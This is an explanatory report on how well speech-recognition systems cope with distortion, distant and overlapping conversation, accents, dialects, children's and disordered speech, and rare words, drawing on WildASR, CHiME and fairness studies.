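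One system also accounts for much of the 0.59. The word error rate of Deepgram's Nova 2 rose from 6.0% on clean speech to 71.0% at a distance. The other six systems had error rates between 5.1% and 8.9% at a distance, and lost between 0.18 and 0.43 of a nine. The median loss of 0.26 is probably the better guide, and it still means 80% more errors. Recovering that loss would take about eight years at the average pace of improvement on Switchboard since 2000.

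The G.711 average has the same problem. The error rate of Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio rose from 5.8% to 48.3%, while none of the other six models rose by more than 0.6 percentage points. Qwen2-Audio had an error rate of only 8.8% on GSM, which does more damage to the sound, so its failure on G.711 seems specific to that model rather than a general effect of phone lines. A company that runs a call centre would want to know about it, but could not learn it from a score on clean speech.

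Systems with the same clean score also came apart under stress. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o Transcribe both had an error rate of 2.8% on the clean readings, but at a distance they had 5.1% and 7.5%. ElevenLabs' Scribe V1 coped with clipping better than any other system and with noise gaps worse than any other. (ElevenLabs had already replaced it with Scribe v2 by February 2026, so some of these weaknesses may be gone.)

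Tay and colleagues also looked at how errors are distributed across recordings as conditions get worse. As they added echo, Qwen2-Audio's overall error rate rose gradually, but the error rate for the worst tenth of recordings rose faster. They suggest finding the point where the worst-tenth curve turns sharply upwards and treating it as the limit of safe use, beyond which a product might decline to transcribe. This limit seems more useful to a designer than the average error rate, because a good average doesn't help a user whose recording is in the worst tenth.

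### Conversation and gaps

The seven systems averaged word error rates of 19.9% on clean conversation and 4.1% on clean readings. The difference is 0.69 of a nine, which is more than the loss from any of the five changes on read speech. Part of it may come from how the transcripts treat hesitations and half-words, which matter much more in conversation, and the two sets also have different speakers.

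Most of the distortions lowered reliability by fewer nines on conversation than on read speech, even when they added more errors to conversation. Echo, for example, raised the error rate by 12 percentage points on conversation and about 5 on read speech, but it lowered reliability by 0.20 of a nine on conversation and 0.36 on read speech, because the conversations started from a much higher error rate.

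Noise gaps were the exception. They contain at most two seconds of noise and cover no speech, yet they raised the average error rate on English conversation to 87.6%. The rate rose to 138.7% in Japanese and 140.5% in Korean, which are scored by character instead of by word, so the systems must have added at least 39 characters for every 100 that people spoke. In Chinese, the same gaps raised the error rate only from 14.6% to 24.9%.

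Strong systems also failed here. Across the four languages, Gemini 3 Pro had an average error rate of 3.8% on clean readings and 61.2% on conversation with noise gaps. It's not clear why the gaps affected read speech so much less. Perhaps complete sentences give a model more context for filling a gap than fragments of conversation do.

The effects of the other changes also varied by language. GSM compression raised the error rate by 3 points on English conversation and by 28 points on Korean conversation, so a developer shipping a product in Korean would learn very little from the English result.

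### Children, older adults and accents

For a second part of WildASR, the researchers collected real recordings of particular groups of speakers, in English and Chinese only. They applied only basic processing, such as matching the loudness, so the speaker is the variable here. The table shows the range across the seven systems.

| Speakers | English (words) | Chinese (characters) |
|---|---|---|
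| Children | 18.2–29.4% | 23.4–65.1% |
| Older adults | 0.2–2.9% | 18.6–52.6% |
| Accents | 2.2–6.8% | 7.5–62.5% |

Children's speech was hard for every system. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.74 of a nine on English-speaking children. Children have higher voices and uneven rhythm, and stumble more than adults. The English sample is only 300 clips, about 20 minutes of speech, so the exact figures could easily change.

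The English results for the other two groups, older and accented speakers, look too good to generalise. Whisper's error rate was 0.2% on the older speakers, defined as 50 and above, against 4.2% on the clean readings. Age surely doesn't make speech easier to recognise, so these recordings were probably easy or familiar from training. The paper describes the accents as non-native, but Canadian and Australian speakers make up about a quarter of the accent set.

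In Chinese, Qwen2-Audio had the lowest error rate for all three groups. On regional accents its error rate was 7.5%, compared with 37.9% for the next best system. Tay and colleagues think its training data covered more Chinese speech. Chinese results also depended heavily on how the request to the model was worded. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten versions of the same instruction to transcribe the audio, the standard deviation of the error rate was at most 0.6 points in English but 46.1 points on Chinese children's speech.

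### Short replies and cut-off sentences

People often say only one or two words to a voice assistant, and the software sometimes cuts them off. WildASR includes 318 English clips of fewer than six words, averaging 1.2 seconds. Error rates on these clips ranged from 38.7% to 73.9%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest, though it had tied for the lowest on clean readings.

Very short recordings exaggerate word error rate, but many of the transcripts were far from what was said. When a speaker said "Yeah", one system returned a 16-word apology about being unable to listen to audio files, a word error rate of about 1,600%. Another recording, "ah yeah", was transcribed as "I'm with breast" after clipping.

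To test cut-off speech, the researchers trimmed 2,345 English recordings mid-sentence or mid-word and ended the reference transcripts at the same points. Six systems had error rates between 10.6% and 15.3%, while GPT-4o Transcribe had 38.1%. Some errors were invented endings, such as a whole sentence about Putin and the West added to a clip that stopped after "so Putin took the". A system trained mostly on complete sentences can add a likely ending when the audio stops.

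Tay and colleagues worry about invented text because a voice agent acts on the transcript, so the difference between "delete" and "delete all" matters. They therefore also measured the hallucination error rate, which is meant to catch changes of meaning and not just of wording. On short English clips it ranged from 20.5% to 38.5%, and on cut-off ones from 6.1% to 12.4%. It can differ widely from the word-level error rate. On Chinese speech mixed with English, Nova 2 had a word-level error rate of 33.7% and a hallucination error rate of 68.4%.

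Human annotators who transcribed samples from WildASR had an average error rate of 4.7%, so the recordings are mostly intelligible. On short replies, the best machine's error rate was about eight times the human average. But that average doesn't show how people did on the hardest conditions, and they may well find a 1.2-second clip out of context difficult too.

### From simulated noise to real dinner parties

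The CHiME challenges are a longer-running series of tests on noisy and distant speech, and they show how simulated conditions compare with real ones. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) traces their history. The first edition was in 2011, and the first four covered one speaker at a time under controlled conditions, with wholly or partly simulated recordings. Simulation was cheap and let the organisers set the noise level exactly. Later editions tested a different task, so scores from the first four can't be joined to theirs in a single series.

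In 2018 the CHiME organisers moved their test to people's homes. *The fifth 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge* (2018) describes dinner parties recorded with six Kinect devices around the house and microphones that the guests wore. At each party, four friends cooked, ate and walked between rooms for two hours or more, often talking over one another.

That year the organisers' own system had a word error rate of 81.1% on the development set, the recordings that teams may use while building their systems. *Acoustic modeling for Overlapping Speech Recognition* (Manohar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Johns Hopkins team cut it to 69.4%. CHiME-6 reused the same party recordings in 2020, and *Towards a Competitive End-to-End Speech Recognition for CHiME-6 Dinner Party Transcription* (2020) reports an official baseline of 51.76%.

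| Edition | Speech | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHiME-5, 2018 | Dinner parties | 69.4% (Johns Hopkins, development set) | Manohar and colleagues |
| CHiME-6, 2020 | The same dinner parties | 51.8% (baseline, development set) | *Towards a Competitive End-to-End Speech Recognition for CHiME-6 Dinner Party Transcription* |
| CHiME-7, 2023 | The same, other dinner parties, interviews | Above 30% on the CHiME-6 parties (best systems) | Cornell and colleagues |
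| CHiME-8, 2024 | As CHiME-7, plus office meetings | Above 30% on the CHiME-6 parties, about 11% on the meetings (best systems) | Cornell and colleagues |
| CHiME-9, 2026 | Several conversations in one room, with video | 31.4% (development set) | Jiang and colleagues |

The last row comes from *The USTC-NERCSLIP Systems for the CHiME-9 MCoRec Challenge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its figure is for new recordings, so its similarity to the 2024 figure does not mean that progress stopped.

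Some of the early gain came from better-aligned recordings rather than better recognisers. The devices in the 2018 recordings had drifted out of sync, by several seconds in places, and the CHiME-6 organisers realigned them before participants started work.

Scoring also became stricter. CHiME-6 ranked systems with a measure that counts a word as right only if the system assigns it to the right speaker. For CHiME-7 and CHiME-8, Cornell and colleagues used a version that also requires the word to be within about five seconds of the right time. A correct word under the wrong speaker counts as two errors, one missing word and one added word. When the team randomly shuffled the speaker labels in a perfect transcript, the error rate rose to 114%.

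The fall in word error rate from 69.4% in 2018 to a little over 30% in 2024 is a gain of about 0.36 of a nine, or 0.06 a year. That is twice Switchboard's average pace between 2000 and 2021 and three times its pace after 2017. The true pace could be slower, because other 2018 teams may have beaten Johns Hopkins, or faster, because the stricter scoring understates the progress.

The best dinner-party transcripts in 2024 had an error rate of 30%, or about half a nine, which systems reached on Switchboard's telephone speech between 1997 and 2000, roughly a quarter of a century earlier. Error rates on office speech were lower, but still higher than on telephone speech. *Guided Source Separation Meets a Strong ASR Backend* (2019) reported an error rate of around 30% on meetings when Switchboard scores were already close to the human level. The 11% error rate on CHiME-8's office meetings is 0.96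 of a nine, which systems reached on Switchboard a few years before 2015.

### Working out who is speaking

Much of the difficulty in transcribing a dinner party is separating the voices. Nearly all the CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 dinner-party systems first estimated who was speaking when, then used that estimate to isolate each voice, then transcribed it, so an early mistake can harm the later steps. In one part of CHiME-7, the organisers gave systems the correct times for each speaker. Errors fell noticeably on the CHiME-6 parties but, for the best systems, hardly changed on two-person interviews.

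Even counting the speakers is hard. For CHiME-8, the organisers retuned their baseline systems to handle short office meetings with up to eight people, and the systems then miscounted the speakers at the dinner parties. The two best teams handled all the settings reasonably well, but only by combining several recognisers. The most practical entry used only one and still took almost two and a half hours to process an hour of speech.

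CHiME-9 had two tasks (ISCA, 2026). One was enhancing speech for wearable devices. The other, MCoRec, centred on overlapping speech. It puts up to eight people in a room holding up to four conversations at once, with more than 90% of the speech overlapping. Systems get one audio channel and a 360-degree video. *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark* (Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues, 2025) reports that baseline systems using only the audio had error rates above 100%.

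Systems that also used video of the speakers' faces did far better. Jiang and colleagues reached 31.4% on the development set by combining nine system variants, and Klement, Polok and colleagues (2026), in *BUT System Description for CHiME-9 MCoRec Challenge*, reached 33.7%, some 16 points below the baseline. The largest change that Jiang and colleagues report came from better detection of who was speaking, which cut the error rate from 33.6% to 31.2%, while the best of their methods for separating the voices took off only another 0.4 points. The second largest came from removing three speakers whose reference transcripts did not line up with the video, which lowered the final error rate by two points, so on a test this small, faults in the reference transcripts matter even at an error rate of 30%.

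Whether a user would notice a better transcript depends on the use. Cornell and colleagues had a language model summarise the CHiME-8 office meetings from each system's transcript, and another model grade the summaries. Summaries of transcripts with error rates above 50% (about a third of a nine) scored about as well as those from the best system, which had an error rate of 11% (about one nine). The grades dropped clearly only when the researchers deleted half the words at random. Language models may grade fluent text too generously, and the summaries were only about 200 words long. Still, the difference seems to be small for someone who wants the gist of a meeting, though obviously not for someone who needs the exact words.

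### What simulated damage leaves out

WildASR has no overlapping speech, as its authors acknowledge, and CHiME suggests that overlap is one of the main reasons distant speech is so hard to recognize. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, Hume AI, 2026) partly addresses this gap with tests that include background music, crowd noise and people talking over one another.

Real rooms have other complications that a simple simulation lacks. Guests at the CHiME dinner parties wandered from room to room, so the nearest microphone kept changing. Some devices in the office meetings processed the sound before it could be recorded, which may have suppressed some of the speakers.

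Synthetic speech is an even worse substitute. Tay and colleagues used a speech generator to produce sentences that real children had spoken. Whisper's error rate was 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real speech, a gap of 0.77 of a nine. The generator had copied the pitch of a child's voice but not the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation. A developer who tested only on the synthetic voices would have wrongly concluded that Whisper recognizes children's speech well.

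Simulations can also exaggerate real conditions. Few people talk to a phone from 16 metres away, and flattening 40% of the amplitude range is severe. The averages in WildASR depend on how harsh the researchers made the tests, so they are better for judging which system breaks first than for estimating how often a user will meet the problem.

The design also changes one condition at a time, but a real caller may have an echoing kitchen and a bad microphone at once. If the effects on error rate multiplied, the losses in nines would add. With both echo (0.15) and clipping (0.37), the median system would lose 0.52 of a nine, and its error rate on read speech would rise from 3.6% to about 12%. The true figure could be higher or lower. It would be higher if, for example, echo hid the sounds a model needs to recognize clipped speech.

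## Error rates by accent, dialect and speech disorder

A published word error rate averages over speakers, so it can fall a long way while some of them see no improvement. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 3% for nine-tenths of its speakers and 20% for the rest, and everyone says the same number of words. The average is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 20%, or 4.7%. If the developers cut the larger group's rate to 0.4%, a gain of almost 0.9 of a nine, the average halves but the smaller group's transcripts are as bad as before.

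In this example the smaller group accounts for 43% of all errors, so developers trying to lower the average still have some reason to improve recognition of its speech. They have less reason as the group's share of the test shrinks. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) note that accented English makes up only 29 of the roughly 1,800 transcribed hours in VoxPopuli. In a test with that mix, doubling the accented speakers' WER from 20% to 40% would raise the average by 0.3 percentage points.

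Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested two Whisper models on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud. Overall WER fell from 12.6% with the medium model to 11.0% with the larger large-v3, but for speakers with Indian accents it rose from 13.2% to 19.0%. The larger model got fewer of these speakers' words wrong, but it added 9.6 words per 100 that nobody had said, compared with 1.5 for the medium model. Many of the added words came from loops. In one, a sentence about military officers was transcribed as "the 1st day of" again and again. On US accents the larger model added fewer than one word per 100, so a developer who tested mainly on Americans would hardly have noticed the problem.

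### The 2020 study of Black and white speakers

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known measurement of a gap between groups. The researchers tested the commercial services of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recordings of linguists' interviews with 73 Black speakers in Princeville (a rural town in North Carolina), Washington DC and Rochester, New York, and 42 white speakers in Sacramento and Humboldt County, California. The Black speakers used African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety with its own pronunciation and grammar, to varying degrees. The researchers chose 2,141 excerpts from each group, matched on length and the speaker's age and gender, totalling 19.8 hours.

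The average WER across the five services was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's service was the most accurate, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's was the least accurate, at 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest rate, 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

The gap between Black and white speakers looks larger in the distribution of error rates than in the averages. Koenecke and colleagues treated a transcript as unusable if more than half its words were wrong, which was the case for 23% of the Black speakers' excerpts and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

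The researchers then tried to find out which part of the software caused the gap. A recogniser cannot write a word that is missing from its vocabulary, so they estimated each service's vocabulary from every word it had written for any speaker. Google's covered 98.7% of the words the Black speakers used and 98.6% of the words the white speakers used. The other services had similar coverage, so vocabulary could not explain the 16-point gap in error rate.

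Grammar was harder to test because the companies do not publish their language models. The researchers substituted three public ones, including OpenAI's GPT-2, and measured perplexity. Some AAVE constructions were harder for the models to predict. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor". Over whole excerpts, though, the Black speakers' words were easier to predict (45 against 55 with GPT-2), at least partly because they used fewer different words, so a language model like these should have made fewer mistakes on their speech.

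That left the sound of the speech as a possible explanation. The researchers found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said.

| Service | WER for Black speakers | WER for white speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% | 2.3 |
| IBM | 21% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% | 2.3 |
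| Google | 17% | 11% | 1.5 |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 1.9 |

Black and white speakers both had lower error rates on these short, common phrases than on the full interviews, but the rate for Black speakers was still about twice as high. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the gap came from the acoustic models, probably because they were trained on too little audio from Black speakers.

The matched phrases rule out wording as the cause, but they cannot separate the effect of a speaker's pronunciation from that of region or recording equipment, because the two groups came from different collections. The Princeville interviews, recorded on cassette tape in 2004, had the highest median error rate, 38%. Tape cannot fully explain the gap, since the digital recordings from Washington had a median of 31%.

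Dialect fits the pattern better. A linguist counted AAVE features in 150 of the excerpts and found an average of 0.19 per word in Princeville, 0.09 in Washington and 0.05 in Rochester. Rochester's median error rate was 20%, close to Sacramento's 18%, so Black speakers who used few of these features got transcripts almost as accurate as those of white speakers.

### Whether the gap has closed

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, compared Black and white speakers from one region, as Koenecke and colleagues had hoped somebody would. They used recordings from Washington State and services they had tested in 2022. Sixteen people, four from each of four ethnic groups, read single words inside the frame "write … today". The mean WER was 15% for white speakers, 20% for Black speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American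 people, and 23% for Mexican American speakers.

The paper describes the gap as consistent across services, but IBM's service had the same WER, 21%, for Black and white speakers, and Amazon's rates were only two points apart. The speakers read a word list, which brings out fewer dialect features than conversation does, and there were only four per group, so the smaller gap may be weak evidence of progress.

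Error rates are higher in ordinary conversation. According to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, Amazon's general transcription service had a median WER of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients talking to their nurses in home healthcare. The figures come from *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024).

The best evidence on newer models is the second half of the study by Ginjala and colleagues, which tested nine open models on Fair-Speech. This Meta collection has about 26,000 recordings of people across the United States reading the same prompts. Black speakers had the highest WER of the seven ethnic groups with every model, and for eight of the nine models the difference from white speakers was statistically significant.

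| Source | Speech and system | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Interviews, five services | 35% | 19% | 16 | 1.8 |
| Scott and colleagues | Word lists, four services | 20% | 15% | 5 | 1.3 |
| Zolnoori and colleagues | Home care, Amazon (medians) | 50% | 33% | 17 | 1.5 |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Read prompts, Whisper large-v3 | 10.3% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
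| Ginjala and colleagues | Read prompts, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Except in the last two rows, the recordings differ from row to row, so the table does not show a trend. The comparison in those two rows depends heavily on the measure. Whisper is the one model with no significant gap between Black and white speakers, but its near-equality comes from a high error rate for white speakers. It made more errors on Black speakers than Qwen3 did, so a Black customer would be better off with Qwen3 despite its wider gap. Whisper's WER for some other ethnic group was only about 3.3%, judging by the ratio that Ginjala and colleagues report between the highest and lowest groups.

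The gap in percentage points is also a poor measure of progress because it shrinks when error rates fall by the same proportion for every group. If every group's error rate fell tenfold, 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers would become 3.5% and 1.9%. The gap would shrink from 16 points to 1.6 without any work aimed at Black speakers, who would still have 1.8 times as many errors as white speakers. The drop from 16 points in 2020 to 5.7 with Qwen3 is partly due to this effect and partly due to easier speech.

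Measured in nines, recognition accuracy for Black speakers was 0.27 behind that for white speakers in 2020 and is 0.48 behind with Qwen3. At the average rate of improvement on Switchboard since 2000, those gaps equal roughly 9 and 16 years of progress. On these numbers the gap has not closed, and it may have widened in relative terms on the most accurate of the nine models. A cleaner test would run Koenecke and colleagues' recordings through today's services, which is feasible because they published their data and code.

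### Non-native and regional English

The gap between native and non-native speakers can be much larger. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025) tested five systems on 24 people whose first languages were Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish or Vietnamese. Each read the same 100 sentences, which contained only common words. Four Americans who had read the same sentences served as a comparison. In a second task, 22 of the 24 told a story from pictures about two people who mix up their suitcases.

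McGuire used match error rate, which adds the inserted words to the denominator so the result cannot exceed 100%. At low error rates it is almost the same as WER.

| System | US speakers, reading | Hindi speakers, reading | Vietnamese speakers, reading | All non-native speakers, telling a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI Universal-2 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Deepgram Nova-2 | 0.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% | 8.5% |
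| RevAI V2 | 0.7% | 3.9% | 16.5% | 6.3% |
| Speechmatics Ursa 2 | 0.6% | 3.1% | 14.3% | 7.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 12.4% | 9.0% |

Averaged over the five systems, accuracy was 2.2 nines for the Americans and 0.8 for the Vietnamese speakers on the same sentences. A buyer who tested only on Americans would have found the systems practically identical, but RevAI's error rate on the Vietnamese speakers was a third higher than AssemblyAI's. There were only four speakers per language, so individual voices affect the averages. The error rate was 18% for the Vietnamese men and 11% for the women.

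RevAI was the worst system on read sentences and the best on stories. Much of that reversal comes from hesitations. Learners say "um", repeat themselves and restart sentences, and many recognisers delete these hesitations to make transcripts easier to read. The deletions count as errors, as Google's did on Switchboard. When McGuire set the systems to keep hesitations, Whisper's error rate on the stories fell from 14.2% to 9.0% and RevAI's from 10.3% to 6.3%.

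Even with those settings, the systems differed widely in which disfluencies they transcribed. RevAI preserved 32 of 40 repetitions and AssemblyAI preserved nine, but AssemblyAI transcribed nearly as many fillers as the speakers had said, while Whisper transcribed fewer than half as many. These differences matter to a teacher judging fluency but hardly at all to someone reading the story.

Whisper has no setting for hesitations, so McGuire had to prompt it with examples. The prompt "um, uh" made it add a made-up clause about picking the right suitcase, and another prompt made it end one story with a farewell to video viewers. The best prompt included words from the story itself, a hint that the other systems did not get.

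Metzger and colleagues ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, they compared a standard accent (American or southern British) with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish speakers compared with southern British speakers, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers compared with Americans reading from *The Little Prince*.

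The gap fell significantly over the period on only two of the eight sets. On one, recordings of British and Irish accents, it widened again with each of the last few releases, and the newest system's gap was back at the average for the whole period. On the other, the collection McGuire used, even the system that did best on Vietnamese speakers was 10 points worse on them than on Americans.

The small sample weakens the case for stagnation. With only 16 systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate improvement could easily go undetected. The systems also had different purposes. The largest setback, 65 points for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, came when Meta's MMS followed a version of Whisper, and anyone who kept using the older system would have avoided it. Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, and its developers acknowledged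 that Whisper beat it on some standard tests.

Still, the setbacks were larger for some speakers than for others. On the sentences where Nkore speakers fared worst, when a system did worse than an earlier one, the average increase in error was 14.1 points for Nkore speakers and 2.7 for Americans. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, a leader on the Open ASR average, had error rates 7 and 10 points higher than older Whisper versions on two minority accents. Metzger and colleagues, three of whom work at the company Koel Labs, think developers miss such losses because they seldom test for them. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports used a test meant to include a range of accents, and three systems' reports had none.

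### Wider tests and Indian languages

Hugging Face has begun to add such tests to the Open ASR Leaderboard. *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language* (Bezzam, Banga and colleagues) describes one addition, which covers Indian English and Hindi with 4,888 speakers. No speaker appears in both the public and the private part. Two more varieties followed on 6 November 2026, according to *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, ausyeternal and colleagues, 2026).

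Separate scores for each accent are more useful to a Nigerian buyer than a better-balanced average, which would hide the Nigerian result again. They might also catch the kind of setback that Metzger and colleagues found, provided developers check them before releasing a model.

Error rates for Indian languages themselves are far higher than for English. The Indian company Sarvam AI says its Saaras V3 model has a WER of about 19.3% on the ten most popular languages in the IndicVoices test, lower than Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o Transcribe and Scribe v2. These results come from the company's own tests, as reported in Shivam (2026), *Saaras V3 beats Gemini, GPT-4o on Indian speech benchmarks, says Sarvam AI*. Sarvam trained the model on more than a million hours of audio.

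Cambridge's system also had a WER of 19.3% in March 2000, on Switchboard. The comparison is unfair to the newer model in at least one respect, because some Indian languages use one word where English uses several, which raises WER.

### Speech disorders

Dysarthria and aphasia cause different problems for a speech recogniser. In dysarthria, weak or poorly controlled muscles slur or slow the speech, so the sounds are unusual but the sentence is normal. In aphasia, which usually follows a stroke, the speaker has trouble finding words or building sentences, although each sound may be clear. The healthcare review cites work on dysarthric speech showing that general-purpose models need dedicated adaptation before they can serve people with dysarthria reliably.

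Evidence from other speakers suggests that recognisers are likely to fail on aphasic speech in two ways. People with aphasia often restart or repeat words, and a recogniser that tidied up the language learners' stories would probably remove these restarts and repetitions too, although speech therapists want to see them. People with aphasia also pause for a long time. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence into ordinary recordings, the error rates of Whisper and IBM's Granite models rose steadily with the length of the silence, while those of the Qwen3 and Canary models hardly changed. In one of the smaller Whisper models, silence equal to a quarter of the recording roughly quadrupled the error rate for speakers with African accents but barely changed it for Canadians. A clinic could therefore get very different results from two models with the same published score.

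A therapist may also need a record of how somebody pronounced a word, but an ordinary recogniser writes the nearest correct word instead. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* describes a model that writes down speech sounds, intended partly for screening children whose speech develops unusually. It gets 36% of sounds wrong for children aged three and four and 16% for those aged twelve and over, compared with 66% and 42% for the model DrivenData tested it against. At those rates the software might flag a child for a specialist to see, but it gets about a third of the youngest children's sounds wrong, which is too many for a diagnosis.

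### What causes the gaps

The evidence that pronunciation helps explain these errors has become stronger since 2020. Scott and colleagues compared linguists' notes on how each speaker said each word with what the services wrote. Errors clustered on known features of dialect, especially for Black speakers. If someone pronounces "pen" like "pin", the service writes "pin", and if someone drops the last sound of "test", it writes "tess". The researchers checked 200 errors by ear and on spectrograms, and about 85% of those they had attributed to pronunciation showed the expected feature in the audio.

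The method assumes that a wrong word reflects a misheard sound, which nobody can verify inside a commercial system. The frame "write … today" also gives a language model no context for identifying the word spoken, whereas in conversation a phrase like "a pen and paper" would make it clear. The word lists may therefore overstate how much pronunciation matters in everyday use.

There is less evidence that vocabulary and grammar cause the gaps, but researchers had reason to look again because many recognisers now generate text with a large language model trained mostly on standard written English, which might "correct" dialect. Ginjala and colleagues found no sign that this widens racial gaps. IBM's larger Granite model, which uses such a language model, had the smallest ratio of error rates between ethnic groups among the more accurate models. Accent gaps seemed to depend more on how heavily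 a model compresses the sound before the language model receives it. Among three models of about the same size, the ratio of error rates between the worst and best accents was 1.8 with the lightest compression, 2.0 with medium compression and 3.3 with the heaviest. But this comparison covers only three models, and for ethnicity the heaviest compression did better than the lightest.

Some of the measured gap probably comes from inaccurate reference transcripts. McGuire found that Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 5.4% on non-native speakers, while an earlier study had reported 15.7% for the same model on a different collection. He suspects that the earlier study scored the model against the paragraph speakers were supposed to read, so any misreading counted as a recognition error. Non-native speakers probably misread more often, which would exaggerate the gap. McGuire also had to correct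 the official transcripts of the suitcase stories, which had missing words and inconsistent spelling.

The correct transcript of dialect speech may be unclear. Koenecke and colleagues changed "aks" to "ask" in their references because no service spells the word the way some speakers say it. In Lithuanian, where dialects also differ in word endings, the choice of spelling can determine which model scores best.

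### Training on the missing speech

The Lithuanian evidence comes from *Lithuanian Dialect Speech Recognition Study* (Jarašiūnas, 2026), a controlled experiment at Digisensus, which sells software for analysing customers' calls. Jarašiūnas fine-tuned an existing recogniser on 420 hours of Lithuanian telephone speech, then compared adding about 82 hours of dialect speech with adding 82 hours of other spontaneous speech. He also tried transcribing the dialect recordings in dialect spelling and in standard spelling.

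| Added training speech | Dialect test, dialect spelling | Dialect test, standard spelling | Dialect test, either spelling accepted | Ordinary telephone test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.8% | 34.2% | 10.6% |
| Other spontaneous speech | 40.0% | 34.1% | 32.4% | 10.3% |
| Dialect speech, dialect spelling | 31.3% | 36.7% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Dialect speech, standard spelling | 37.5% | 26.9% | 26.0% | 10.6% |

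Extra speech of any kind helped a little, and dialect speech helped much more. When either spelling counts as correct, the best model made 24% fewer errors than the one with no extra speech, a gain of 0.12 of a nine. This directly supports the view that missing training data is a large part of the problem, which Koenecke and colleagues could only infer. About two-thirds of the improvement in dialect spelling came from the first 25 hours, although that figure is from a single training run.

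Training on the dialect recordings hardly changed WER on the ordinary telephone test, so a company that tracked only that score would have concluded that the recordings were a waste of money. On a separate test of customer-service calls, the recordings cut WER from 44.9% to about 39%, compared with 41.7% for the other speech. The size of that gain is uncertain because results on the customer calls varied a good deal between training runs.

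Even after the remedy, the error rate for dialect speakers was about two and a half times the rate on the ordinary telephone test.

Recognition of children's speech improved more. With Gates Foundation funding, DrivenData assembled a large collection of transcribed English child speech and ran a public competition to build models on it. DrivenData reports that the resulting word model makes roughly half as many errors as the leading open alternatives, which would be a gain of 0.3 of a nine. The model's WER is 5% for speakers aged 12 and over, 10% to 11% for ages 5 to 11, and 31% for ages 3 and 4.

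Collecting speech in under-represented dialects is expensive, partly because someone has to find it. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes a cheaper way to start, in which a classifier trained on a small amount of African American English picks out more from other recordings for use in training. The same paper notes that people whom a recogniser keeps misunderstanding may slow down or change how they speak. If they do, the recordings a company gathers from its own users will contain less of the speech it most needs, and its measured error rate for those users will be lower than if they spoke naturally.

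## Names, numbers and rare words

An average error rate can hide high error rates on particular words, as well as for particular speakers. If a doctor dictates "take fifteen milligrams with the evening meal", one recogniser might leave out "the" and another might write "fifty" for "fifteen". Each has made one error in seven words, a word error rate of 14%, but only the wrong dose could hurt anyone.

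Word error rate (WER) does not take into account what the reader will do with the words, which has let laboratories score phone calls, audiobooks and dictation in the same way without first agreeing on which words matter. But the words that carry most of the information are often too few to change the score much. In the dictation test by Mansoor and colleagues, 183 of the 10,776 words were names. Without its custom-vocabulary option, Deepgram's service was 9.7 percentage points less accurate on names than on other words, which added only about 0.2 points to its WER.

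Every system in that test did worse on names overall, but only Deepgram's gap remained clear after correction for the number of comparisons. On quiet recordings, no system had a clear gap. However, the scripts used names like "Maria" and "Notion", which are not rare.

### Why rare words fail

Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, tested recognition of words that seldom occur in training data. On YouTube recordings, Whisper large-v2 had an error rate of 48.1% on the rare words and 5.0% on the rest, a difference of almost one nine of reliability. Rare words made up about 2% of the speech, so the overall WER was 5.8%.

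One cause is the way a recogniser chooses between candidates. The probability of a word given the sound depends on how well the sound fits the word and on how likely the word was in the first place:

P(word | sound) ∝ P(sound | word) × P(word)

Older systems calculated separately how well the sound fits a word and how common that word is in its position, while newer networks learn the two together. Suppose a caller gives her name as Maris, and the sound fits "Maris" five times better than "Maria". If "Maria" is 200 times as common in that position, it is 40 times as probable overall, so the software writes "Maria".

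A shortage of examples of a word also makes the network unreliable at matching it to the audio, because the training data seldom or never paired that sound with that spelling. People have the same difficulty, as professional transcribers did with "Bentsy" on CallHome.

Context helps much less with names and codes than with ordinary words. A wrong verb often clashes with the rest of its sentence, which can help the model correct it, but a booking code ending in B is as plausible as one ending in P. Longer codes are also more likely to contain a mistake. If each character independently had a 2% chance of being wrong, about 11% of six-character codes and 22% of twelve-character codes would contain at least one error.

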